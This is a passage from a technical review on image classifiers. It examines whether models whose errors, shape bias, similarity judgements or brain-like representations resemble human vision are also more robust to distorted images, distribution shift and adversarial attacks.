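1. Measure agreement on one set of images, such as blurred and darkened photographs, using the answers of people who actually saw them.
2. Measure reliability on different images with another kind of shift, such as a new camera or a new location. The correct labels should come from a source other than people's perception of those images, such as a record of which animal was in front of the camera.
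3. Compare systems that are equally accurate and abstain on the same share of images, so that neither accuracy nor general caution can explain the result.
4. Include many independently trained networks.

If systems with higher agreement no longer made fewer costly errors under these conditions, the original correlation would probably reflect general competence and caution.

VisAlign could support part of this test. Lee and colleagues host a 900-image test set with hidden labels and a public leaderboard, and each entry must supply all eleven scores for every image. So they could measure agreement on only the 200 uncertain images, for which the survey supplies people's answers, and count serious errors on the other 700. They could also set each system's threshold so that all systems abstained equally often.

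The published averages give only a rough indication, because they do not show how many costly errors fell in each category. On the uncertain images, the ImageNet-trained ViT had a distance of 0.262 from the surveyed answers when it used softmax abstention and 0.452 when it used the nearest-neighbour method. The softmax version was much closer to people's answers, but it made more than two and a half times as many costly errors over the whole test set.

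## Do more human-like models cope better with corrupted and unfamiliar images?

The VisAlign study compared 40 systems built on five network designs, and measured agreement and errors on the same images. Other researchers have compared larger and more varied collections of existing models, and several used separate images to measure agreement and errors. They often find that more human-like models are also more robust. But the link is weak once they control for accuracy on ordinary images, and it varies with how they measure agreement, how difficult the images are and which models they compare.

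### 52 models on the model-vs-human images

Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models in 2021 and found that the best had caught up with people in accuracy on distorted images but still made quite different errors.

| Observer | Training images | OOD accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 million | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101x1 | 14 million | 0.67 | 0.25 |
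| ViT-L | 14 million | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Average person | – | 0.72 | 0.43 |

Noisy Student was nearly twice as accurate as AlexNet but hardly more consistent with people. The upper limit on κ is probably not the main reason, because a person and a model with average accuracies of 72% and 83% could reach a κ of about 0.69, although the limit is lower in the easiest conditions.

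Across all 52 models, the published scores for OOD accuracy and κ correlate at 0.53. The correlation is 0.75 among the 24 standard ImageNet networks, most of which are weak by today's standards. Among the 12 models with larger training sets, it is −0.55, but excluding Noisy Student changes it to 0.04. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but anyone choosing between strong models would have learned little about their accuracy from κ.

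The relationship between accuracy and κ also depended on the type of image. Accuracy predicted κ almost perfectly on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue conflict images and blurred photographs, where people were more robust than most models. On the other twelve image sets, where many models outperformed people, the more accurate models were no more human-like. This fits the expectation that κ rises as a model approaches human accuracy and stops rising once the model passes it.

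The gap in error consistency persists on newer tests. On LAION-C, error consistency (κ) between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. Li and colleagues collected only one human answer per image, so they could not measure error consistency between people.

### Similarity judgements and the U shape

Agreement in internal representations may be a better sign of robustness than shared errors. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this on 491 models in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*. They measured alignment using more than 425,000 judgements from 1,200 people of how similar two pictures are, then examined robustness and few-shot learning (learning a new class from a handful of examples).

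Their theory predicts an unusual relationship. Imagine a teacher who describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it more like a bear or a truck?". The student interprets the answers using their own sense of similarity, which contradicts the teacher's on a share ε of the questions. The usable information in each answer, in bits, is

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

If the student disagrees on 10% of the questions, each answer carries about 0.53 bits of information. At 50% disagreement, an answer carries no information, because the student could do as well by tossing a coin. At 90%, it carries 0.53 bits again, because a student who knows that they nearly always disagree can reverse every answer. Learning should therefore be easiest when alignment is very high or very low and hardest in between, which gives a U-shaped curve.

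The robustness results showed a similar dip. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for groups of five models. Alignment is the correlation between the models' similarities and people's.

| Test images | Most aligned | Nearest the average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R: paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch: black-and-white sketches | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |
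| ImageNet-A: unaltered photographs that most networks get wrong | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |

The most aligned models did best on every test, but the least aligned came second, ahead of those with average alignment. Raising a model's alignment from very low to average might therefore make it less robust.

These groups also differ in ordinary accuracy, so Sucholutsky and Griffiths calculated partial correlations, which remove the linear effect of ImageNet accuracy. They correlated robustness with the squared distance of each model's alignment from the average, so that very high and very low alignment both counted as large. The correlations with the share of correct answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.24, so alignment accounted for roughly 2% to 6% of the remaining variation. Alignment itself, without the squaring, correlated almost as strongly with robustness on renditions and sketches, and more strongly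 on ImageNet-A. This is some evidence that alignment adds a little information once accuracy is known, but the evidence for a U shape in robustness is modest.

The dip may also have a different cause from the one in the theory. In the theory, the low point comes when teacher and student disagree on half of the questions. The statistical test put it at the average alignment of the 491 models, which may not be the same point.

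The few-shot results suggest another problem with using alignment as a proxy. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from one example per class when the new classes were everyday objects in natural photographs, much like the pictures in the similarity judgements. The relationship was weaker for greyscale pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits. Alignment was therefore less informative when the new images were less like the pictures that people had judged, but a proxy is most useful for images unlike any that researchers have tested.

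### One scale for 65 distortions

The studies so far give each model one agreement score, or one per type of image. An average over several distortions is hard to interpret because it isn't known whether a given level of blur is as difficult as a given level of noise. To make distortions comparable, Xu and colleagues (2026) used people's accuracy as a common scale of difficulty for 65 conditions from the model-vs-human data, each consisting of one distortion at one strength.

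They first convert each person's accuracy a into a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. They then calculate Glass's Δ, a standard measure of the size of a difference:

Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u.

Here l_d is the average logit for the distorted images, l_u is the average for undistorted images, and s_u is the standard deviation for undistorted images. A more negative Δ means a harder condition. In these data l_u was 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, and s_u was 0.28. This gives the following values:

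| Human accuracy | Δ |
|---|---|
| 89% | 0 |
| 75% | −3.7 |
| 50% | −7.6 |
| 25% | −11.6 |
| 6.25% (guessing) | −17.3 |

Distortions that look nothing alike can be about equally hard for people. For example, one level of blur was about as hard as one level of a filter that does the opposite and keeps only fine detail.

A statistical clustering method then sorted the conditions into four regimes. In the reference regime, the images are undistorted or barely changed. In the near-OOD regime, people's accuracy falls moderately, and in the far-OOD regime it falls much further. In the extreme regime, people can only guess. The far-OOD regime is the least clearly defined, probably because few conditions fall in that range.

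Xu and colleagues tested 31 models: 13 convolutional networks, nine models they classed as vision transformers, and nine vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. One of the nine classed as transformers, EfficientNet, is a convolutional network. They expressed each model's agreement as a share of the human level and left out the extreme regime.

Vision-language models agreed with people most consistently, ranking high under both mild and severe distortion. Convolutional networks agreed with people significantly more than transformers did under mild distortion (near-OOD), and significantly less under severe distortion (far-OOD). Blur was an exception, because transformers agreed with people more even when it was mild. Transformers were also typically more accurate than convolutional networks on undistorted images, and often at least as accurate on mildly distorted ones.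 Someone choosing between the two families by their agreement with people on slightly noisy images would therefore have picked the convolutional networks, whose errors bore almost no resemblance to people's under strong noise.

Because models can change rank in this way, their order on a single agreement score depends on the mix of images in the test. Suppose that a convolutional network reaches 60% of the human level under mild distortion and 10% under severe distortion, while a transformer reaches 45% and 35%. If half of the test conditions are mild, the transformer has the higher average, 40% against 35%. If four fifths are mild, the convolutional network leads with 50% against 43%.

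Something like this may have happened with the 2021 results. Geirhos and colleagues found that transformers had higher overall κ values than convolutional networks, even after allowing for training-set size and training method. The 2026 analysis uses the same human data but finds the opposite under mild distortion. The two studies tested different models and used partly different measures, so averaging over difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

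Anyone using agreement as a guide should therefore measure it on images as difficult as those they expect in use. Agreement on pictures taken in light haze is not a good guide to agreement in dense fog. The ranking of models by agreement also does not show whether agreement in haze predicts *accuracy* in fog.

### Shape bias across hundreds of models

Shape bias is easier to measure than error consistency because it needs no new human answers, so researchers have calculated it for many models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compares 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine qualities. Models with a higher shape bias tended to be more accurate on ordinary images and to keep more of that accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image.

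The choice of images partly explains the second relationship. Hesse and colleagues measured robustness to unfamiliar images using renditions, sketches, stylised pictures, edge drawings and silhouettes. In at least four of these five sets, the object's usual texture is missing or replaced. A model that relies on shape will do better on them, but this doesn't show that it would cope better with fog or a new camera.

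The study also compares groups of similar models that differ in training. The last two columns of the table show the average model's accuracy as a fraction of its ordinary accuracy, so 1.00 means no loss.

| Change from standard training | Shape bias | Kept on unfamiliar styles | Kept under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on adversarial images | 0.29 → 0.72 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.66 → 0.62 |
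| Self-supervised training, then fine-tuning | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| Vision-language training | 0.35 → 0.56 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.62 → 0.60 |

Adversarial training more than doubled shape bias but did not significantly change robustness to unfamiliar styles. Self-supervised training substantially improved that robustness but hardly changed shape bias. Only vision-language training changed both by a large amount, and it did not improve robustness to corruption.

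The vision-language models also had a calibration error nearly eight times that of their standard counterparts (0.0337 against 0.0044). These models have a high shape bias, and in the 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, vision-language models had the most consistently human-like errors. A user who chose one for those reasons could still get confidence scores that don't match its accuracy well. Some of the difference in calibration may be because these models classify by matching images to class names, without training on ImageNet's labels.

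A study of 326 varied models cannot easily separate shape bias from the network's design or its training data. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, therefore compared 48 networks that all had the ResNet-50 design and had seen no images from outside ImageNet. The networks differed only in how their developers had trained them. Six of them illustrate the results, with accuracy in per cent:

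| Training method | Shape bias | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern training recipe (torchvision V2) | 0.17 | 80.3 | 50.0 | 28.4 |
| Original recipe | 0.21 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 24.1 |
| Added noise | 0.51 | 67.2 | 44.4 | 20.0 |
| Varied distortions (DeepAugment + AugMix) | 0.52 | 75.8 | 59.5 | 32.6 |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.72 | 54.5 | 28.8 | 18.6 |
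| Stylised images only | 0.81 | 60.2 | 39.8 | 30.1 |

Two networks with almost the same shape bias differed by 15 percentage points in accuracy on corrupted images. The network with the lowest shape bias in the table was more accurate on these images than the one with the highest. Across all 48 networks, ordinary accuracy fell steadily as shape bias rose, the reverse of what Hesse and colleagues found. Among networks that were not adversarially trained, those with a higher shape bias tended to be moderately better at recognising sketches, renditions and stylised pictures, but not corrupted images.

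Differences in training data could explain why the two studies disagree about ordinary accuracy. Hesse and colleagues compared transformers trained on ImageNet with similar ones trained on the larger ImageNet-21K. Those trained on ImageNet-21K had a higher shape bias (0.42 against 0.39), higher ordinary accuracy (84% against 81%) and greater robustness to corruption. So when a study mixes models trained on small and large datasets, shape bias and accuracy can rise together even if shape bias does not improve accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper avoided this problem by using only networks trained on ImageNet.

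Gavrikov and Keuper also examined how networks and people differ in the range of detail they use to recognise objects. People use a narrow range, neither very coarse nor very fine, and noise outside it hardly disturbs them. Networks use a wider range, but those with a narrower, more human-like one tended to be more accurate on both ordinary and corrupted images. This is evidence for a link between human-like vision and robustness, although there were many exceptions, and the networks with the narrowest range were often not the best.

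However, Gavrikov and Keuper also found a case in which a less human-like ability went with greater robustness. Networks that could label some images reduced to fine detail, which people would probably not recognise, tended to do better on every test except adversarial attacks. The benefit levelled off quickly, and Gavrikov and Keuper warn that the networks may be using accidental clues in the datasets.

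### Brain scans and unusual images

In a May 2026 conference study, *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues compared the representations of 70 ImageNet-trained models with brain scans of people viewing natural and synthetic images. They measured each model's effective robustness, which is its accuracy under shift beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts. A link between this measure and similarity to the brain therefore cannot simply mean that better classifiers are more brain-like.

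Models robust to changes in texture had representations more similar to scanned activity in V1 and V2, two early visual areas, whichever kind of image people had viewed. For V4 and IT, later areas more closely involved in recognising objects, similarity was associated with robustness only when people had viewed synthetic images.

This result supports the case for agreement because it goes beyond ordinary accuracy and compares models that were all trained on ImageNet. It also suggests that the usual brain scans, taken while people look at ordinary photographs, may miss the similarities that matter for robustness. However, Choksi and colleagues report no correlation coefficients in their abstract, so the strength of the link is unknown. They examined four brain areas, two kinds of image and several robustness tests, and some correlations can appear by chance among so many combinations. Repeating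 the study with new models and scans could test the specific pattern they found.

### Training data, model size and families

Training data is the most obvious common cause of agreement and robustness. In the 2021 scores, the 12 models with larger training sets had an average OOD accuracy of 0.70 and an average κ of 0.23, compared with 0.55 and 0.19 for the other 40. When Geirhos and colleagues regressed both quantities on training-set size and a few other model features, the regressions explained 58% of the variation in accuracy and 50% of the variation in κ. Training-set size was highly significant for both.

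Factors other than the amount of data also matter. Noisy Student had nearly as many training images as CLIP but a much lower κ. To test whether CLIP benefited from better labels, Geirhos and colleagues used it to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. This brought no real improvement in accuracy under shift or in agreement with people. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method on images and captions also did poorly on distorted images. CLIP's success seems to depend on a combination of design and training whose effects Geirhos and colleagues could not fully separate.

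The same difficulty affects the vision-language models in the 2026 study. They were trained on far larger collections of images with text, while most of the other models were trained only on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues suggest that learning from text may make these models' confusions more human-like, but the extra images could also be responsible. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of design and training with their data.

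Model size can improve robustness without changing agreement with humans. The 2021 study included three versions of SimCLR, a self-supervised ResNet-50, that differ in width. OOD accuracy rose from 0.60 for the narrowest to 0.64 and then 0.68 for the widest, but κ stayed at 0.18, so it could not have been used to pick the most robust of the three.

Finally, many of the models in these studies are closely related. On sketches, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two different designs both trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.74, while ResNet-50 and a copy trained on stylised images reached only 0.44. Xu and colleagues found that models of the same broad family had much more similar patterns of agreement with people than models of different families, especially under severe distortion. Of Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 networks, 15 came from a single adversarial training project and differed only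 in the settings of the attack. In the study of 491 models, all the BEiT transformers had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so this one family may account for much of the left side of the U-shaped curve for few-shot learning.

Counting relatives as independent makes a weak correlation look more certain than it is. If a study has n models in families of m, it contains roughly as much evidence about a correlation as

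n / (1 + (m − 1) × r_a × r_b)

independent models, where r_a and r_b express how alike the members of a family are in agreement and in robustness, from 0 to 1. Suppose that 491 models came in families of ten and that both values were 0.7. They would then be worth about 91 independent models. A correlation of 0.18, typical of those that Sucholutsky and Griffiths report, would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 studies with 491 independent models, but about once in 11 with 91.

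Researchers can reduce this problem by leaving out one model family at a time, fitting the relationship between agreement and robustness on the rest, and checking whether it predicts the robustness of the omitted family. This also resembles the situation of a buyer judging a new kind of model.

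## Does agreement with people go with resistance to adversarial images?

An adversarial image contains small, deliberate changes that people usually cannot see but that switch a classifier's answer, for example from "bear" to "truck". Since people still see a bear, one might expect more human-like classifiers to be harder to fool. Some researchers have tested whether human-like models resist attacks better, and others have tested whether models that resist attacks classify images more as people do.

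### How attacks and defences work

An attacker with access to a network searches for a small change δ to an image x that makes the correct label y as unlikely as possible:

choose δ to maximise L(x + δ, y), with every |δ_i| ≤ ε.

L is the loss, which rises as the network's score for the correct label falls, and ε is the most that any colour value may change. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so the common limit of 4/255 lets each value change by up to four. The attack computes which direction to change each value to raise L, changes them all slightly, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats.

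Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still labels correctly after an attack. Measuring it with a weak attack gives too high a figure, so researchers often use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network throughout training and teach it to give each altered image its original label.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) explain in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that resistance to attack is only half of what human-like perception would require. A fully resistant network gives the same label to all images that people cannot tell apart. For a network to be human-like, people should also recognise the same class in any two images that are the same to the network. A program that answered "bear" to every image would pass the first test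 on any photograph of a bear, but it would fail the second because people would recognise different classes in the images it treats as the same.

### Brain-Score and robust accuracy

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether human-like models are more secure by comparing 118 models' scores on 106 Brain-Score benchmarks with their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They ran the attack with limits of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. These are far weaker than the usual 4/255, but a stronger attack would have reduced many models' accuracy to nearly zero and left little variation to explain.

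In an expanded version from January 2026, Hoak and colleagues repeated the analysis with 144 models and 105 benchmarks. They calculated separate averages for the neural, behavioural and engineering benchmarks. The engineering benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on ordinary and distorted images, without any comparison with people. The table shows how much of the variance in robust accuracy each average explained.

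| Average score | 118 models, best result | 144 models, weakest attack | 144 models, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 13% | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 7.1% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 27% | 19.4% | 2.3% |

These relationships are weak. An explained variance of 7.1% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27, and in both versions the behavioural average was a significant predictor only at the weakest attack. The engineering average did best, so models' accuracy was a better predictor of their resistance to a weak attack than their similarity to people was.

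Accurate models start with an advantage, which explains some of this, because robust accuracy can hardly exceed ordinary accuracy and a very weak attack leaves many correct answers unchanged. Hoak and colleagues did not adjust for ordinary accuracy, so the small neural and behavioural figures may partly reflect it too.

### The best of 106 benchmarks

Hoak and colleagues also correlated each benchmark with robust accuracy separately, because an average can hide a good predictor among many poor ones. Many behavioural benchmarks had negative correlations at the two stronger attacks, so models closer to people on these tests tended to be easier to fool. Several tests of shape against texture, such as accuracy on cue conflict images and shape bias, had some of the highest positive correlations at the strongest attack. A comparison with activity in the visual area V2 while the animals viewed textures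 also predicted robust accuracy well.

A link between shape bias and adversarial robustness is plausible because an attack adds a faint pattern to the picture and leaves the object's outline almost intact. But adversarial training could produce the same correlation by itself, because it is designed to increase robustness and, as Hesse and colleagues found, it also greatly increases shape bias. The first version of the study included only a handful of adversarially trained models, but a few models that score highly on both measures can create a correlation across the whole set.

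Searching through 106 benchmarks also makes a chance finding likely. If no benchmark were related to robustness, and the benchmarks and the 118 models were all independent, the strongest correlation would still typically be about 0.25, positive or negative. But nine of the models were versions of a single network called ReAlnet, and many others were variants of ResNet-50, so the models were not independent. If they were equivalent to only 40 independent models, the strongest correlation would typically be about 0.42. Overlap between the benchmarks lowers these figures somewhat, because similar benchmarks give fewer separate chances of a high correlation.

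In the first version of the study, the neural benchmarks kept fairly steady, positive correlations as the attack grew stronger, while the engineering benchmarks had a mix of positive and negative ones. In the second version, the engineering benchmarks had the steady, positive correlations and the neural ones were mixed. The shape-against-texture benchmarks were among the best predictors in both versions, which makes a fluke less likely, but both versions drew on the same library of models. A convincing test would choose one of these benchmarks in advance and try it on new model families.

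The expanded version also maps the models, placing those with similar benchmark scores close together. The robust models form a tight cluster, while the vulnerable ones are scattered. Hoak and colleagues conclude that a particular kind of alignment leads to robustness. But the robust models might equally cluster because they were trained in similar ways, and the map uses engineering scores as well as measures of likeness to people.

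### Images designed to divide robust classifiers

If resistance to attack made a classifier more human-like, the most resistant classifiers should agree well with people on difficult images. Reznik and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with four adversarially trained networks: ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. These networks still labelled 42% to 62% of ImageNet photographs correctly under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255.

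Ordinary photographs are a poor way to compare such classifiers, because they mostly give the same answers. The researchers instead made *controversial stimuli*, images designed to make two classifiers disagree. They did this as follows:

1. Pick two classifiers and give each a different target class, such as "lion" for the first and "golden retriever" for the second.
2. Produce candidate pictures with an image generator that learned from ImageNet, using a mixture of the two classes.
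3. Calculate −log f₁(lion) − log f₂(retriever) for each candidate, where f₁ and f₂ are the two classifiers' scores. The result is close to zero only when each classifier is confident of its own target.
4. Move the search towards the best candidates and repeat, for up to 500 rounds.

The generator keeps the images looking like objects. In earlier work that changed pixels directly, images on which two robust networks disagreed were often unrecognisable, so people's answers about them meant little.

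There were 1,008 images, three for each combination of the six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes. Each of 60 participants saw 168 of them, chose between the two target classes without a time limit, and rated their confidence.

On the images made to target them, the four classifiers matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The majority answer of the other participants was right 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. Even when all ten participants chose the same label, the classifiers matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When the researchers also considered how confident people and classifiers were, they found a weak relationship for the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and no significant one for the two transformers.

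### Was chance agreement built in?

Part of this result comes from the design, which forces the four classifiers' scores to average about 50%. For each image, two classifiers disagree and the participant must choose one of their two labels, so each answer matches exactly one of the two.

The classifiers' scores did not all have to be close to 50%, though. A classifier with human-like category boundaries would have won nearly every contest, and its rivals would have scored below 50%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by replacing people's answers with simulated ones based on one classifier's preferences, with enough random variation to match the disagreement between real people. That classifier then scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the images targeting it. In the real experiment, no classifier stood out in this way.

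The test is severe because the search targets a particular classifier and can exploit any flaw in it, even one that would rarely matter in ordinary use. The test shows that each classifier confidently mislabels some images that people find easy, and that a search can find them without much trouble. It doesn't measure how often a camera would record such an image. People may have similar flaws, but nobody can check by running the same search on an individual human brain.

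The same four classifiers agreed with people more often, 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, on images made to divide two of the others. Much of their disagreement with people on images that targeted them therefore came from flaws specific to individual networks. The 17 further robust classifiers, which were not targeted either, agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, still much less often than two people agreed with each other.

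Among those 17 classifiers, the more robust ones did not agree noticeably more with people. Robust accuracy across the 17 ranged from 42% to 64% under a strong single attack. Two measures of agreement had rank correlations between −0.31 and 0.15 with robust accuracy, ordinary accuracy and model size, and none was significant. With only 17 models, though, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link.

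### Images that are the same to a network

Other experiments are more favourable to adversarial training. They study invariances, which are changes to an image that don't affect how a system responds to it. People are invariant to modest changes in lighting, for example, so they still recognise a bear in shadow. To find a network's invariances, researchers start with an image that looks nothing like a particular photograph and adjust it until the network responds to both in almost the same way. They then ask people whether the two look alike.

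Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, started with random noise and changed it until the network's representation of it, near the end of the network, matched that of a target photograph. They then showed people the result and asked whether it looked more like the photograph or the original noise. The table shows the percentage of times people chose the photograph.

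| ImageNet network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.0 | 93.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 5.3 | 99.5 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0 | 95.5 |

Adversarial training makes images that a network represents alike look more alike to people, and this effect is one of the largest in the field. A network with ordinary training can represent a picture that people see as noise in almost the same way as a photograph of a bear. After adversarial training, a picture that the network represents in the same way as the photograph usually looks like the photograph to people too.

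The benefit depends on more than how robust the network becomes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, two adversarially trained networks had similar robust accuracy, 48.4% for VGG-16 and 52.9% for DenseNet-121. People chose the target image 38.8% of the time for VGG-16 and 98.7% of the time for DenseNet-121.

Nanda and colleagues also searched for images that matched the photograph inside the network but looked as different from it as possible. Agreement then fell to between 0% and 14% for every network they tested, including the adversarially trained ones. This resembles the result for targeted classifiers, but the figures come from software that estimates how similar two images look to people. The search optimized directly against that software's estimates, and no human participants checked the images, so the true figures may be higher.

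Feather and colleagues used a similar method and called the resulting images *model metamers*, after the term for physically different colours that look identical to people. They made metamers for successive stages of many networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. People easily recognised metamers from early stages, but those from the last stages of ordinary networks often looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable, though still less so than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not help, so the improvement did not come just from training on altered images.

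Across 26 varied visual models in this study, adversarial robustness had a rank correlation of 0.73 with how recognisable the models' metamers were to people. Most of this correlation came from the difference between models with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. Something about the training made models more human-like, but the most robust ones were not clearly the most human-like.

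Feather and colleagues also compared two versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust, neither of them adversarially trained. One filtered out fine detail before reducing the image's resolution, and the other, VOneAlexNet, had a first stage modelled on the visual area V1. The first network's metamers were much more recognisable. This is further evidence that agreement with human perception and robustness can vary independently, but only if VOneAlexNet's robustness was measured accurately. Hoak and colleagues excluded networks of this kind because AutoAttack did not work properly on them, and they suspect that earlier studies overestimated these networks' robustness.

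Metamers closely match a photograph's activations inside the network, so they show only a small part of the image changes that leave its response nearly the same. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) searched for images that differed as much as possible from a reference image, whether in the pixels, a middle layer or a deep layer, while keeping the network's response for a class, such as "cup", nearly unchanged. Maximizing the difference in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, while maximizing it in the deep layer changed more abstract properties, such as the object's pose.

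Twenty-five people then tried to classify the images from 12 options. They recognised the images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 more often than those from an ordinary one, whichever layer the researchers had used. But the advantage shrank with deeper layers, as images from the adversarially trained network became harder to recognise and images from the ordinary network became easier. Adversarial training had apparently made the network's tolerance of simple changes more human-like than its tolerance of changes in pose and structure.

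That network was trained to resist changes limited in total size. When training instead limited the change to each colour value separately, as in the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, recognisability did not fall with depth. The evidence for this second kind of training comes only from other networks' classifications of the images, not from people's.

### How many images count as a cat?

A study from March 2026 asks how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, consider all the images that a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence, including images that look like noise to people. They start with random noise, adjust it until the network reaches that confidence, and repeat this many times to get a sample. They then estimate the number of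 dimensions of the sample, roughly the number of independent ways in which its images vary. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

d = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²,

where λ_i is the variance along direction i. If the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in any other, d is 3. If nearly all the variation lies in one direction, d is close to 1.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values. Photographs of one class had about 10 dimensions by this measure, while the images that an ordinary network accepted had about 3,060. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy went with fewer dimensions, but the images that even the most robust networks accepted had about 250. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment" because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each extra dimension only doubled the number of distinct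 images, 240 extra dimensions would multiply that number by about 10⁷².

This offers a geometric explanation of adversarial images. If the images that a network labels "cat" extend in almost every direction, some of them will lie close to any photograph of a dog, so an attacker can reach one with a small change. In a simplified model of images with D colour values, the main part of the expected squared distance from a random image to a region with d dimensions is (D − d)/6, which shrinks as d grows. Measurements on the real networks showed the same trend.

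On this account, robustness and human-like perception should improve together. The generated images gave this some support. Nearly all of them looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. These came from the classes with the fewest dimensions. A network with a robust accuracy of 43% produced nothing recognisable.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between networks and people. It counts only photographs as images people would call cats, but people would also accept drawings, strange colours and heavy noise. The study did not measure how many dimensions that larger set has, and no participants judged the generated images. Still, its broad conclusion that the most robust networks are closer to people than ordinary networks are, but still far from them, agrees with the experiments on invariances.

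### Shared invariances and different boundaries

Adversarial training can bring a network closer to people in some respects but still leave it at chance on controversial images. For example, a series of pictures, numbered from 0 to 100, might gradually turn a lion into a golden retriever. People might switch from "lion" to "retriever" at 50, classifier A at 30 and classifier B at 70. All three would give the same answers to ordinary photographs, which lie near the two ends, and small changes to those photographs wouldn't change their answers.

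Between 30 and 70, however, A labels the pictures "retriever" and B labels them "lion". A search for images that the two classifiers label differently will find only pictures in this range. People agree with B in the lower half of the range and with A in the upper half, so each classifier agrees with people on 50% of these pictures. Over the whole series, though, each agrees with people on 80%.

Reznik and colleagues explain their result in much the same way. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of the training photographs, and a limit of 4/255 is less than 2% of the range of each colour value. The training does not directly determine where one category ends and another begins in the large space between photographs. Two networks can therefore learn to ignore the same small changes, as people do, and still divide that space differently. Real images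 vary in thousands of ways, not just one as in the example, so there is much more room for such differences.

Many images under ordinary distribution shift also lie outside the small neighbourhoods that adversarial training controls. A sketch of a bear, for example, differs from any photograph of one by far more than four steps per colour value. Feather and colleagues compared the recognisability of metamers with accuracy under shift and found rank correlations of −0.16 for the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C and −0.17 for the model-vs-human images. Neither was significant, so there was no evidence across these 26 models that those with more human-like invariances performed better on sketches, silhouettes or noisy photographs.

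## Does training a model to be more human-like make it more reliable?

Comparisons of existing models cannot show whether human-like vision makes a classifier reliable, so some researchers have trained networks to be more human-like and measured how their reliability changed.

Such training usually changes more than agreement with people. Suppose that a network labels 50% of corrupted photographs correctly, and that further training on human similarity judgements raises this to 56%. The extra training might have helped whatever the judgements were. To check, researchers could train another copy for just as long on the same judgements after shuffling them between images. The part of the gain that comes from people is then

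gain from the human signal = reliability with the human signal − reliability with a matched non-human signal.

If the shuffled copy reached 54%, the human signal would account for two of the six points. Researchers also need to measure agreement with humans before and after training, because training meant to make a network more human-like does not always do so.

### Training on stylised photographs

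The best-known intervention is meant to raise shape bias. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues redrew each ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. A bear kept its outline, but brushstrokes replaced its fur. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on the redrawn pictures with the original labels.

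Stylising the photographs removed most of the useful texture. A network that could use only patches nine pixels wide had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of stylised ones, even after training on stylised pictures. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79% on the stylised pictures, so it must have combined information from larger areas.

Stylised training raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.22 to 0.81. The network also became more accurate under almost every distortion in the study, including noise and low contrast, although it had not been trained on any of them. Blur was the exception, perhaps because paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network relied on sharp edges. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%.

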